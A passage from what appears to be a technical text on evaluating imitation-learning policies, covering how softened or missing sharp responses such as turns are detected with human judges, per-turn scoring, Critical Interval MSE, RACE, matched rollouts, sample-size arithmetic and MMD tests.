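Softened responses would at least help naturalness if smoother movement always looked more human. Two studies of navigation in a commercial 3D video game give some evidence on whether it does. Their computer players learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so the studies are evidence of how observers judge movement but not of how imitators move.

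In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to reach a marked place on the map. Both received their position and the direction of the goal, and one, the hybrid agent, also received a coarse depth image. The judges were 60 employees of the researchers' organisation, in two groups of 30. Each judge watched ten pairs of short videos and chose the video in each pair that seemed more likely to show a human player. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the two agents.

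Both agents reached the goal reliably, but judges could usually tell them from people, picking the human 84 per cent of the time against the hybrid agent and 77 per cent against the other. Yet when the two agents appeared side by side, most judges found the hybrid agent more human, although it was easier to tell from a person. This preference was stronger in the group that had also seen the hybrid agent beside people (78 per cent) than in the group that had not (62 per cent).

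Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, identified three faults in the same two agents: sudden turns and wild camera swings, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They trained a new agent with a penalty for each fault and gave it more turning angles so that it could turn more finely. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal.

Crowd workers then judged six pairs of videos each, choosing the video that showed movement more like a person's in the real world. Their median accuracy was 83 per cent for each of the old agents (50 judges per agent) and 50 per cent for the new agent (92 judges). Milani and colleagues say an agent passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median includes 50 per cent, and only the new agent passed.

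This is a lenient standard, because the study only failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. With six pairs per judge, a median of 50 per cent means three right answers. The new agent also differed from the old ones in several ways, so something other than smoother turning may have persuaded the judges.

Two researchers sorted 395 of the judges' written reasons into categories such as smoothness, purposeful movement, avoiding collisions and responding to the surroundings. About 40 per cent of the remarks about human-like movement concerned smoothness, as did 49 per cent of those about movement that seemed artificial. Judges mostly described human-like movement as smooth and artificial movement as jerky.

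Some judges instead said they took smoothness as a sign of a machine. This was more common among judges who identified the human in no more than 80 per cent of their pairs. Milani and colleagues suggest that these judges expected artificial players to move more perfectly than people. That belief may have misled them only because of the agents they saw. Milani and colleagues point out that picking the jerkier player as the machine works only if nobody has designed the machine to be less jerky than a person. Suspecting the smoother player might work better against an imitator that had softened every quick turn.

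Judges therefore often penalised jerky movement, but they sometimes penalised smooth movement too. Mistakes could count in a player's favour. One judge saw a brief bump into a wall as something a person might do after looking away for a moment. Neither study varied smoothness on its own or tested a late or weakened response to a sudden event, so we can't tell from them how much softening observers would accept.

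### Passing a detector

Asking people to judge how human an agent's behaviour looks is slow, and a trained classifier can only partly replace them. Devlin and colleagues trained six kinds of network to tell human runs from agent runs, and the best classified about 85 per cent of test runs correctly. But none of the networks could reliably predict which of two agents people would find more human.

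A classifier's failure to detect an artificial movement doesn't prove that the movement is human-like either. In *GAN-Aimbots*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2022) compared two kinds of cheating software that help players aim in a shooting game, one rule-based and one trained on recordings of human mouse movements. They warn that the trained kind may evade a detector by exploiting a weakness in it, so they also measured the mouse movements directly.

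| Measure | Unaided players | Rule-based aid | Trained aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sideways movement per step | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| Average vertical movement per step | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Correlation between sideways and vertical movement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between successive sideways steps | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between successive vertical steps | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

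The correlation between successive vertical mouse steps is nearly the same for the trained aid as for unaided players, while the rule-based aid's is far off. But the trained aid moves the mouse vertically about 46 per cent more than unaided players do. The correlation between successive sideways steps is almost the same for all three, so on its own it can't be used to detect even the rule-based aid.

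The trained aid evaded detection only partly. A detector trained only on rule-based aids had an error rate of 38 or 42 per cent on single movements, depending on the version of the trained aid; guessing would give 50 per cent. Training the detector on recordings of the exact version lowered the error rate to 26 or 28 per cent. When Kanervisto and colleagues averaged this detector's scores over increasing numbers of movements from a game, the error rate approached zero, though not reliably.

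Small differences add up in the same way for softened turns. Suppose people's flicks peak at 900 degrees per second on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and a policy's flicks peak at 800 with the same spread. Someone using the peak speed of a single flick to guess whether a person or the policy made it would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Using the average peak speed of 40 flicks from the same source would reduce that to about 6 per cent.

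Three experienced players of shooting games graded 30-second clips and judged 89 per cent of the clips of unaided play unsuspicious, compared with 62 per cent for the trained aid and 9 per cent for the milder of two rule-based aids. Three judges with experience of reviewing such footage were more cautious about accusing anyone, and their figures were 84, 71 and 42 per cent.

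## Tests that detect lost or altered responses

The easiest way to check for a lost turn is to score the policy on held-out demonstrations, but only at the moments when the demonstrator responded. This requires no rollouts, and it prevents the many frames of straight driving from hiding a missing turn. It can't show what happens once the policy's own actions change what it observes, so other tests run the policy, which takes more work.

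### Scoring each turn from its onset

Engineers first mark the sharp responses in the held-out recordings. At the wall, they could mark an onset wherever the demonstrated turn rate rises above 45 degrees per second, a quarter of its peak. If the recording contains a cue, such as a target appearing, marking it too lets them compare the policy's reaction time with a person's.

They then line up the predicted and demonstrated turn rates at each onset and record four quantities:

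- Share reproduced: the proportion of marked turns in which the policy's turn rate also passes 45 degrees per second
- Delay: how long after the demonstrator the policy passes that rate
- Peak ratio: the policy's highest turn rate divided by the demonstrator's
- Width ratio: how long the policy stays above half of its own peak, divided by the same time for the demonstrator

The table compares four policies with the same mean squared error, 0.10, over the 2 s around the demonstrated turn. A turn rate of 180 degrees per second counts as 1. The last column gives the result if the vehicle made the predicted turn.

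| Fault | Share reproduced | Delay | Peak ratio | Width ratio | Clears the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns late | 100% | 0.10 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Turns weakly | 100% | 0 s | 0.37 | 1.00 | No |
| Turns gently for longer | 100% | -0.17 s | 0.60 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Sometimes doesn't turn | 60% | 0 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | In 60% of runs |

These policies have the same squared error, even though it is measured only around the turn. The four quantities distinguish them, and each fault suggests a different cause.

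Engineers should measure each turn separately before averaging. If they average first, a policy that always turns at full speed but at varying times will look softened, because its average turn rate is low and spread out over time. They should also count the turns that the policy makes when the demonstrator made none. Otherwise a policy that turns constantly would get a perfect score for the share of demonstrated turns it reproduces.

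These scores can still overrate the policy, because it receives the demonstrator's observations throughout the turn. The policy that steers by heading alone would show a delay of 0.05 s and a peak ratio of 1, although it never turns in a rollout. If the policy predicts action chunks, engineers can avoid this by scoring only the chunk predicted from the last observation before the onset. That chunk covers the turn, but the policy predicts it before seeing the demonstrator's heading change.

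Cowling proposes a similar test for robot arms that never leave their rest pose. The test would give each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, in which the arm is still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Cowling has not yet run it, so nobody knows whether it predicts how often an arm starts moving.

When timing varies between demonstrators, even a perfect imitator won't start at the recorded moment. In the flick example, if a demonstrator is still waiting 0.5 s after the cue, they start within the next 0.3 s in about 95 per cent of cases, but seldom in the next frame. For such responses, engineers should draw many predictions and compare the spread of their delays with the spread among demonstrators.

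### Critical Interval MSE

Marking every important moment by hand takes time. Huang and colleagues automate it for robot arms with an AI agent that needs no examples from the task. The agent watches each held-out recording and marks the stretches that involve handling an object, precision near a target, or visibly difficult or risky movement.

Critical Interval MSE is the squared error within those stretches. Before computing it, Huang and colleagues process the predictions as the robot would, for example by averaging overlapping chunks. They also let the predicted and demonstrated actions shift slightly in time relative to each other, by one step in the simulated tests, so that a harmless difference in timing doesn't increase the error. The score is the median over all the marked frames.

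Across the 27 simulated checkpoints, success had a rank correlation of -0.61 with ordinary held-out error and -0.87 with Critical Interval MSE. Selecting a checkpoint by ordinary error gave a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best, while selecting by Critical Interval MSE gave the best checkpoint. Most of the improvement in correlation came from restricting the error to the marked stretches, which alone gave -0.78. The shift in time strengthened the full measure's correlation by only 0.02. The agent's marks don't need to be exact, since the correlation stayed stable when the researchers moved the stretches by up to 40 per cent of their length.

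The results on real robots are less certain. Huang and colleagues compared four policies in each of eight settings and found a perfect rank correlation between error and performance in four of them, but a random ordering of four policies would be perfect one time in 24 on average. The results were less consistent when different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. In one setting, unplugging in unfamiliar surroundings, policies with higher error tended to do better. Critical Interval MSE may therefore partly measure whether a policy moves like the person who recorded the test data.

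The median can fail to detect responses that are only sometimes missing. One policy in the table turns perfectly in 60 per cent of cases and not at all in the rest. If the marked stretches cover exactly the turns, more than half of the marked frames have no error, so the median error is zero and the policy gets a perfect score. Reporting the mean as well, or the share of turns reproduced, would reveal the fault.

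### RACE

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses of average error. Average error treats errors a robot can recover from the same as errors it can't. It also includes predictions after a serious error, which may be for states the robot would never reach.

RACE compares the policy with a set of successful runs. For each observation, it finds similar observations in those runs and measures how much the actions taken there differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold $\eta$. If the policy's deviation from the recorded action is $\delta$, its score at that moment is

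$$w=\exp\left(-\max\left(\frac{\delta}{\eta}-1,\;0\right)\right).$$

A deviation within the threshold scores 1, and one twice as large as the threshold scores 0.37. RACE scores each part of the action separately, such as translation and rotation, then combines the scores, giving low ones more weight. It keeps a running product of the combined scores and averages that product over the run. If a policy matches the demonstrator for half the run and then misses a turn completely, the product drops to almost zero and stays there, so the run scores about 0.5.

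Kim and colleagues trained flow policies ten times on each of eight simulated tasks and used 10 held-out demonstrations to rank the 12 checkpoints from each run. Higher RACE scores are better, and their rank correlation with success averaged 0.83, where 1 is ideal. With the signs of the error measures reversed so that 1 is ideal for them too, the average correlation was 0.52 for the training loss on held-out data and -0.22 for squared error. It was 0.60 for the measure of stray actions that Pan and colleagues proposed. On a drawer task, however, the training loss had a correlation of 0.97 and RACE 0.64.

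One of their experiments closely resembles a lost turn. They added noise to the actions of a policy trained to put a lid on a box, either slightly throughout the run or strongly only while the robot lined up the lid. Both versions changed the mean squared error by about 2.5 per cent. Over 50 rollouts, the noise throughout the run reduced success by 4 percentage points, while the concentrated noise reduced it by 40. RACE fell by 1.4 per cent and 53 per cent respectively.

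Kim and colleagues also tested RACE with successful rollouts from another policy as the reference, and reported correlations of 0.79 without added noise and 0.78 with it. The 0.79 needs checking because the detailed tables list identical RACE results on all six measures for two different tasks, which may be a copying error. Adjusting RACE's settings for each task, instead of using one set for all of them, raised its average correlation across the simulated tests from 0.69 to 0.80.

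The thresholds can hide the kind of error that matters at the wall. Suppose the six recorded observations nearest to the onset include three from just before the turn, with a turn rate of zero, and three from just after it, with a rate of 180 degrees per second. Of the 15 possible pairs, 9 differ by 180, so any quantile above 40 per cent sets the threshold at 180. A policy that keeps driving straight at the onset then scores 1. RACE would detect the error if the policy also failed to turn in the later frames, where all the neighbouring actions agree. But it could give a perfect score to the policy that steers by heading alone. Kim and colleagues warn that variation between successful runs can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error.

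RACE also leaves out the open-or-close command of simple grippers, one of the most abrupt actions a robot arm makes. A policy that moves perfectly but never closes its gripper would receive no penalty for that on the recorded frames.

### Rollouts from matched starts

Engineers have to let a policy act to see whether it starts and completes a turn. In a matched start, they put the policy in a situation a demonstrator once faced, so that the two runs begin alike.

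Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a Los Angeles highway. Starting from a recorded moment, they let the policy drive one car in a simulator while the other cars repeated their recorded paths. They measured how much the car's position, speed and place in the lane differed from the human driver's. They also compared the policy's collisions, hard braking and time spent off the road with those of the human drivers. When they later penalised these events in training, they counted a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² as hard braking and a position at least 0.1 m beyond the road's edge as leaving the road.

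The main policies learned by driving in the simulator and earning a reward for behaviour that a second network could not distinguish from recorded driving. Policies trained by behaviour cloning, included for comparison, stayed close to the human path at first, but their errors grew with time, and they left the road more often than the main policies.

The event rates showed a softened response. The adversarially trained policy with memory matched the human data more closely than the cloned policies on every event measure except hard braking. It braked hard too rarely because it seldom took extreme actions. A much simpler model, which drew its actions from the same distribution regardless of the traffic, never braked hard and collided often. Rare hard braking is therefore a sign of safe driving only if the collision rate is also low.

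Penalising hard braking, collisions and leaving the road during training reduced all three. That makes the driving safer, but if the policy brakes hard less often than humans do, it also imitates them less faithfully. Engineers who want to measure faithfulness need to report how far the rate is above or below the human rate.

A policy might brake hard as often as people do but in different places, so its responses can be badly timed even when the rates match. A stricter test starts the policy from the same situations as the human driver. Among the starts from which the human braked hard, engineers can count how often the policy also brakes hard and measure how much later it does so.

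Collision rates also depend on how the other cars behave. A rule-based driver that should not have collided did so about as often as the adversarially trained policy with memory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this happened because the replayed cars could not fully react to the car under test.

### Rollouts from disturbed starts

Matched starts cover only situations that demonstrators reached. To test how a policy handles its own errors, engineers can shift the start slightly, for example by turning the vehicle 5 degrees or moving it 0.1 m closer to the wall. They can then increase the shift until the policy fails.

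At 2 m/s, a vehicle that starts turning at once at the demonstrated rate can clear a wall 0.64 m ahead. A delay of 0.1 s raises this minimum distance to 0.84 m, and turning at half the rate raises it to 1.27 m. The minimum distance reflects the combined effect of delay and weak turning on the remaining margin, but it can't separate them. A delay of 0.18 s and a turn rate of 115 degrees per second both give about 1.0 m, so engineers also need to record the turn rate during the rollouts.

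A policy may fail after a large disturbance because it is outside the range of its data, not because it softened a response. This would be the case at 0.7 m from the wall if no demonstrator faced the wall from that distance. As disturbances grow, the test depends less on the response in the demonstrations and more on how the policy extends it. To judge whether the policy responds as people do, as well as whether it succeeds, engineers also need people to drive from the same disturbed starts.

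### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose one policy succeeds in 80 per cent of rollouts and another in 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each policy needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8\times0.2+0.9\times0.1)}{(0.9-0.8)^2}=196$$

rollouts. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 199. With 20 rollouts per policy, the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in seven.

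Comparing policies on rare events takes far more rollouts. Distinguishing a crash rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 2,300 per policy, which is feasible in simulation but seldom on a real robot.

Running both policies from the same starts can reduce the number of rollouts needed. In the best case, the stronger policy succeeds from every start where the weaker one does, and about 76 pairs of rollouts are enough to distinguish an 80 per cent success rate from a 90 per cent one. Pairing does not reduce the number if sharing a start does not make the two policies' results more alike.

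Measuring the response itself usually takes fewer rollouts than counting successes. If two policies' delays differ by 0.05 s on average and each has a standard deviation of 0.05 s, about 16 rollouts per policy can detect the difference. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Success* that, because only a small number of rollouts is possible on real robots, evaluations need both more informative measures and more efficient procedures. One such procedure is to check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The test has to allow for these repeated checks, because stopping whenever an ordinary test looks significant would produce too many false alarms.

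### Comparing whole distributions of behaviour

The tests so far require someone to choose what to measure. Maximum mean discrepancy instead compares two collections of behaviour as a whole. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two pieces of human behaviour, and $y$ and $y'$ two pieces of the policy's behaviour, each written as a list of numbers. Their similarity $k$ is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ:

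$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)].$$

The measure is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive if pieces from the same source resemble each other more than pieces from different sources do. The width $\sigma$ determines how large a difference must be to count, and is often set to the median distance between all pairs of pieces.

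Chance alone makes the measured discrepancy differ from zero, so engineers need to know how large it would be if the policy behaved exactly like the demonstrators. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the runs, assigning the labels "human" and "policy" at random and recomputing the discrepancy many times. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which uses the test on genetic data, gives the p-value as

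$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffles, out of $N$, with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 999 shuffles reach the real value, $p$ is 0.005.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why this works for samples of any size. If both groups come from the same distribution, shuffling the labels doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, so the risk of a false alarm stays within the chosen level. That reasoning fails if engineers cut each run into overlapping pieces and shuffle the pieces, because pieces from one run resemble each other. Shuffling whole runs avoids this problem, but the test still needs enough runs to produce a small $p$. Three runs on each side allow only 20 labellings, and swapping the two groups gives the same discrepancy, so $p$ can't fall below 0.1.

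Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, used the discrepancy to compare players moving through 3D games. They cut each run into short windows of 4 to 32 steps and subtracted the starting position from each. They then repeatedly drew smaller random samples, both from the two groups separately and from the pooled data, and compared the resulting discrepancies. In their main setting, the resulting similarity score is close to 90 per cent when two groups behave alike. They chose this method over a permutation test because an earlier test of that kind was so sensitive that its p-values were almost always zero, so it could not rank players.

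They applied this score to Devlin and colleagues' recordings of people and two artificial agents. With windows of 4 steps, two random halves of the human runs scored 90.5 per cent when compared with each other. Compared with the human runs, the hybrid agent scored 19.6 per cent and the other agent 8.6 per cent. The judges had also found the hybrid agent more human-like, but this agreement is weak support for the score, because a random ranking of two agents would match the judges' ranking half the time.

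In their own maze game, Colbert and Saeedi found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning resembled the two human players about as closely as the players resembled each other. But the agent took 30 to 52 per cent more steps than they did to cover each segment of the maze. Short windows of play can match even when the whole route is less direct.

### What matching distributions can miss

Removing the starting position also removes information about where the vehicle turned. If it turns 0.6 m from the wall instead of 1.0 m, each window of its turn looks the same as the demonstrator's until the crash. The late turn is detectable only if the windows include the distance to the wall or begin at a cue.

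The comparison can also miss a lost turn if turns are rare. Suppose turns make up a share $\rho$ of the human windows, and the policy never turns but otherwise behaves identically. The squared discrepancy between human and policy windows is then $\rho^2$ times the squared discrepancy between turning and ordinary driving. If turns make up 1 per cent of the human windows, that factor is one in 10,000, so the squared discrepancy is at most 0.0002. With 1,000 independent windows on each side and the usual choice of $\sigma$, sampling alone typically adds about 0.0008. Comparing only windows that begin at a cue removes this dilution.

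Comparing single frames is weaker still, even when the frames line up in time. Suppose that at the wall, half the demonstrators turn left for ten frames and half turn right for ten. In half the policy's runs, the vehicle turns left for five frames and then right for five, and in the other half it does the reverse. At every frame, half the runs turn left and half turn right, all at the demonstrated rate, so the policy's histogram of turn rates matches the demonstrators' exactly. But each vehicle ends up 0.10 m from the wall, pointing straight at it. Comparing windows that contain the change of direction reveals the fault, because no demonstrator changed direction during a turn.

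### Blinded human judgement

Only human judges can test some properties of a policy, such as whether players can tell it from a human opponent. Judges may also notice faults that nobody thought to measure.

In a blinded test, judges don't know which clips show the policy. The clips should start from matched states, appear in random order and include the cue as well as the response, since judges need to see what caused a reaction to assess it. Some pairs should show two different people instead of a person and the policy. If judges often call one of the people artificial, they are probably reacting to individual style.

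Choosing clips at random can make the test almost useless for rare responses. Suppose a player makes three flicks in five minutes and judges watch 10-second clips. About one clip in ten contains a flick. If every flick by the policy were obviously wrong but judges could find no other difference, they would be right only 55 per cent of the time. It would take about 780 independent judgements to distinguish that from guessing. A few dozen would be enough if every clip were centred on a flick.

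Judges often take jerky movement as a sign of a machine, so a smooth, late turn may look more human to them than the demonstrator's own turn. A good naturalness score therefore can't replace measuring delay and peak turn rate.

### From the result to the cause

Finding where a turn first goes missing narrows down the cause. If the predicted turn is weak on the training demonstrations, the network has not fitted them, possibly because demonstrators disagreed, information was missing, the response was rare, a weight penalty weakened it, or training stopped too soon. If the turn is strong on the training demonstrations but weak on held-out ones, the gaps between recorded states are a likely cause. If it is strong on both but disappears in rollouts, the policy may be relying on the demonstrator's movement to start the turn, or its small errors may be taking it to unfamiliar states.

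Engineers can then change one thing at a time and repeat the test. They should train each version several times, because training randomness alone can change how often a policy responds, as it did across Cowling's four SmolVLA models.

**Denser data near the turn.** Adding recordings from new distances near the wall narrows the gaps and makes the turn a larger share of the data. To separate these effects, engineers can first repeat the existing recordings near the turn, which raises their share but leaves the gaps unchanged. If repetition restores the turn, the turn was too rare in the data, whereas if only the new recordings help, the gaps were too wide. With the smallest-weight fit, halving the spacing from 0.2 m to 0.1 m should halve the distance by which the turn starts early.

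**Added history.** If giving the policy earlier frames restores the turn, the demonstrators were probably using information that the current frame lacks. If the turn doesn't return, the result is harder to interpret, because memory also gives the policy misleading correlations to learn. In the highway experiments, memory helped the adversarially trained policies but tended not to help the cloned ones. A cleaner test is to add only the quantity suspected to be missing, such as the vehicle's speed or the time since a cue.

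Engineers can test whether averaging caused the softening by changing the loss. They keep the same network and data, but train the network to represent a distribution over actions and then sample actions from it. If averaging was the cause, individual turns should return to full strength, and their timing should vary as it did between demonstrators. If each turn is still weak, averaging was probably not the main cause. Longer training is then worth trying, since it should sharpen turns that the network was slow to learn.

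**Shortening the chunks** needs no retraining if the policy already predicts several actions, because the robot can carry out fewer of them before observing again. When a cue appears at a random moment, the policy can't respond until half a chunk later on average, so shortening chunks from 0.5 s to 0.2 s should reduce the average delay by 0.15 s. If the delay doesn't change, it comes from something else, such as the demonstrators' reaction time. If the robot starts to hesitate or switch between plans, the long chunks were probably making up for missing memory.

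A change that restores the response identifies a contributing cause, but not necessarily the only one. In Cowling's tests, removing the idle frames and brightening the light each helped a diffusion policy start moving. The brighter light barely helped SmolVLA, which started in 36 of 50 rollouts instead of 32, so two policies with the same problem may need different fixes.
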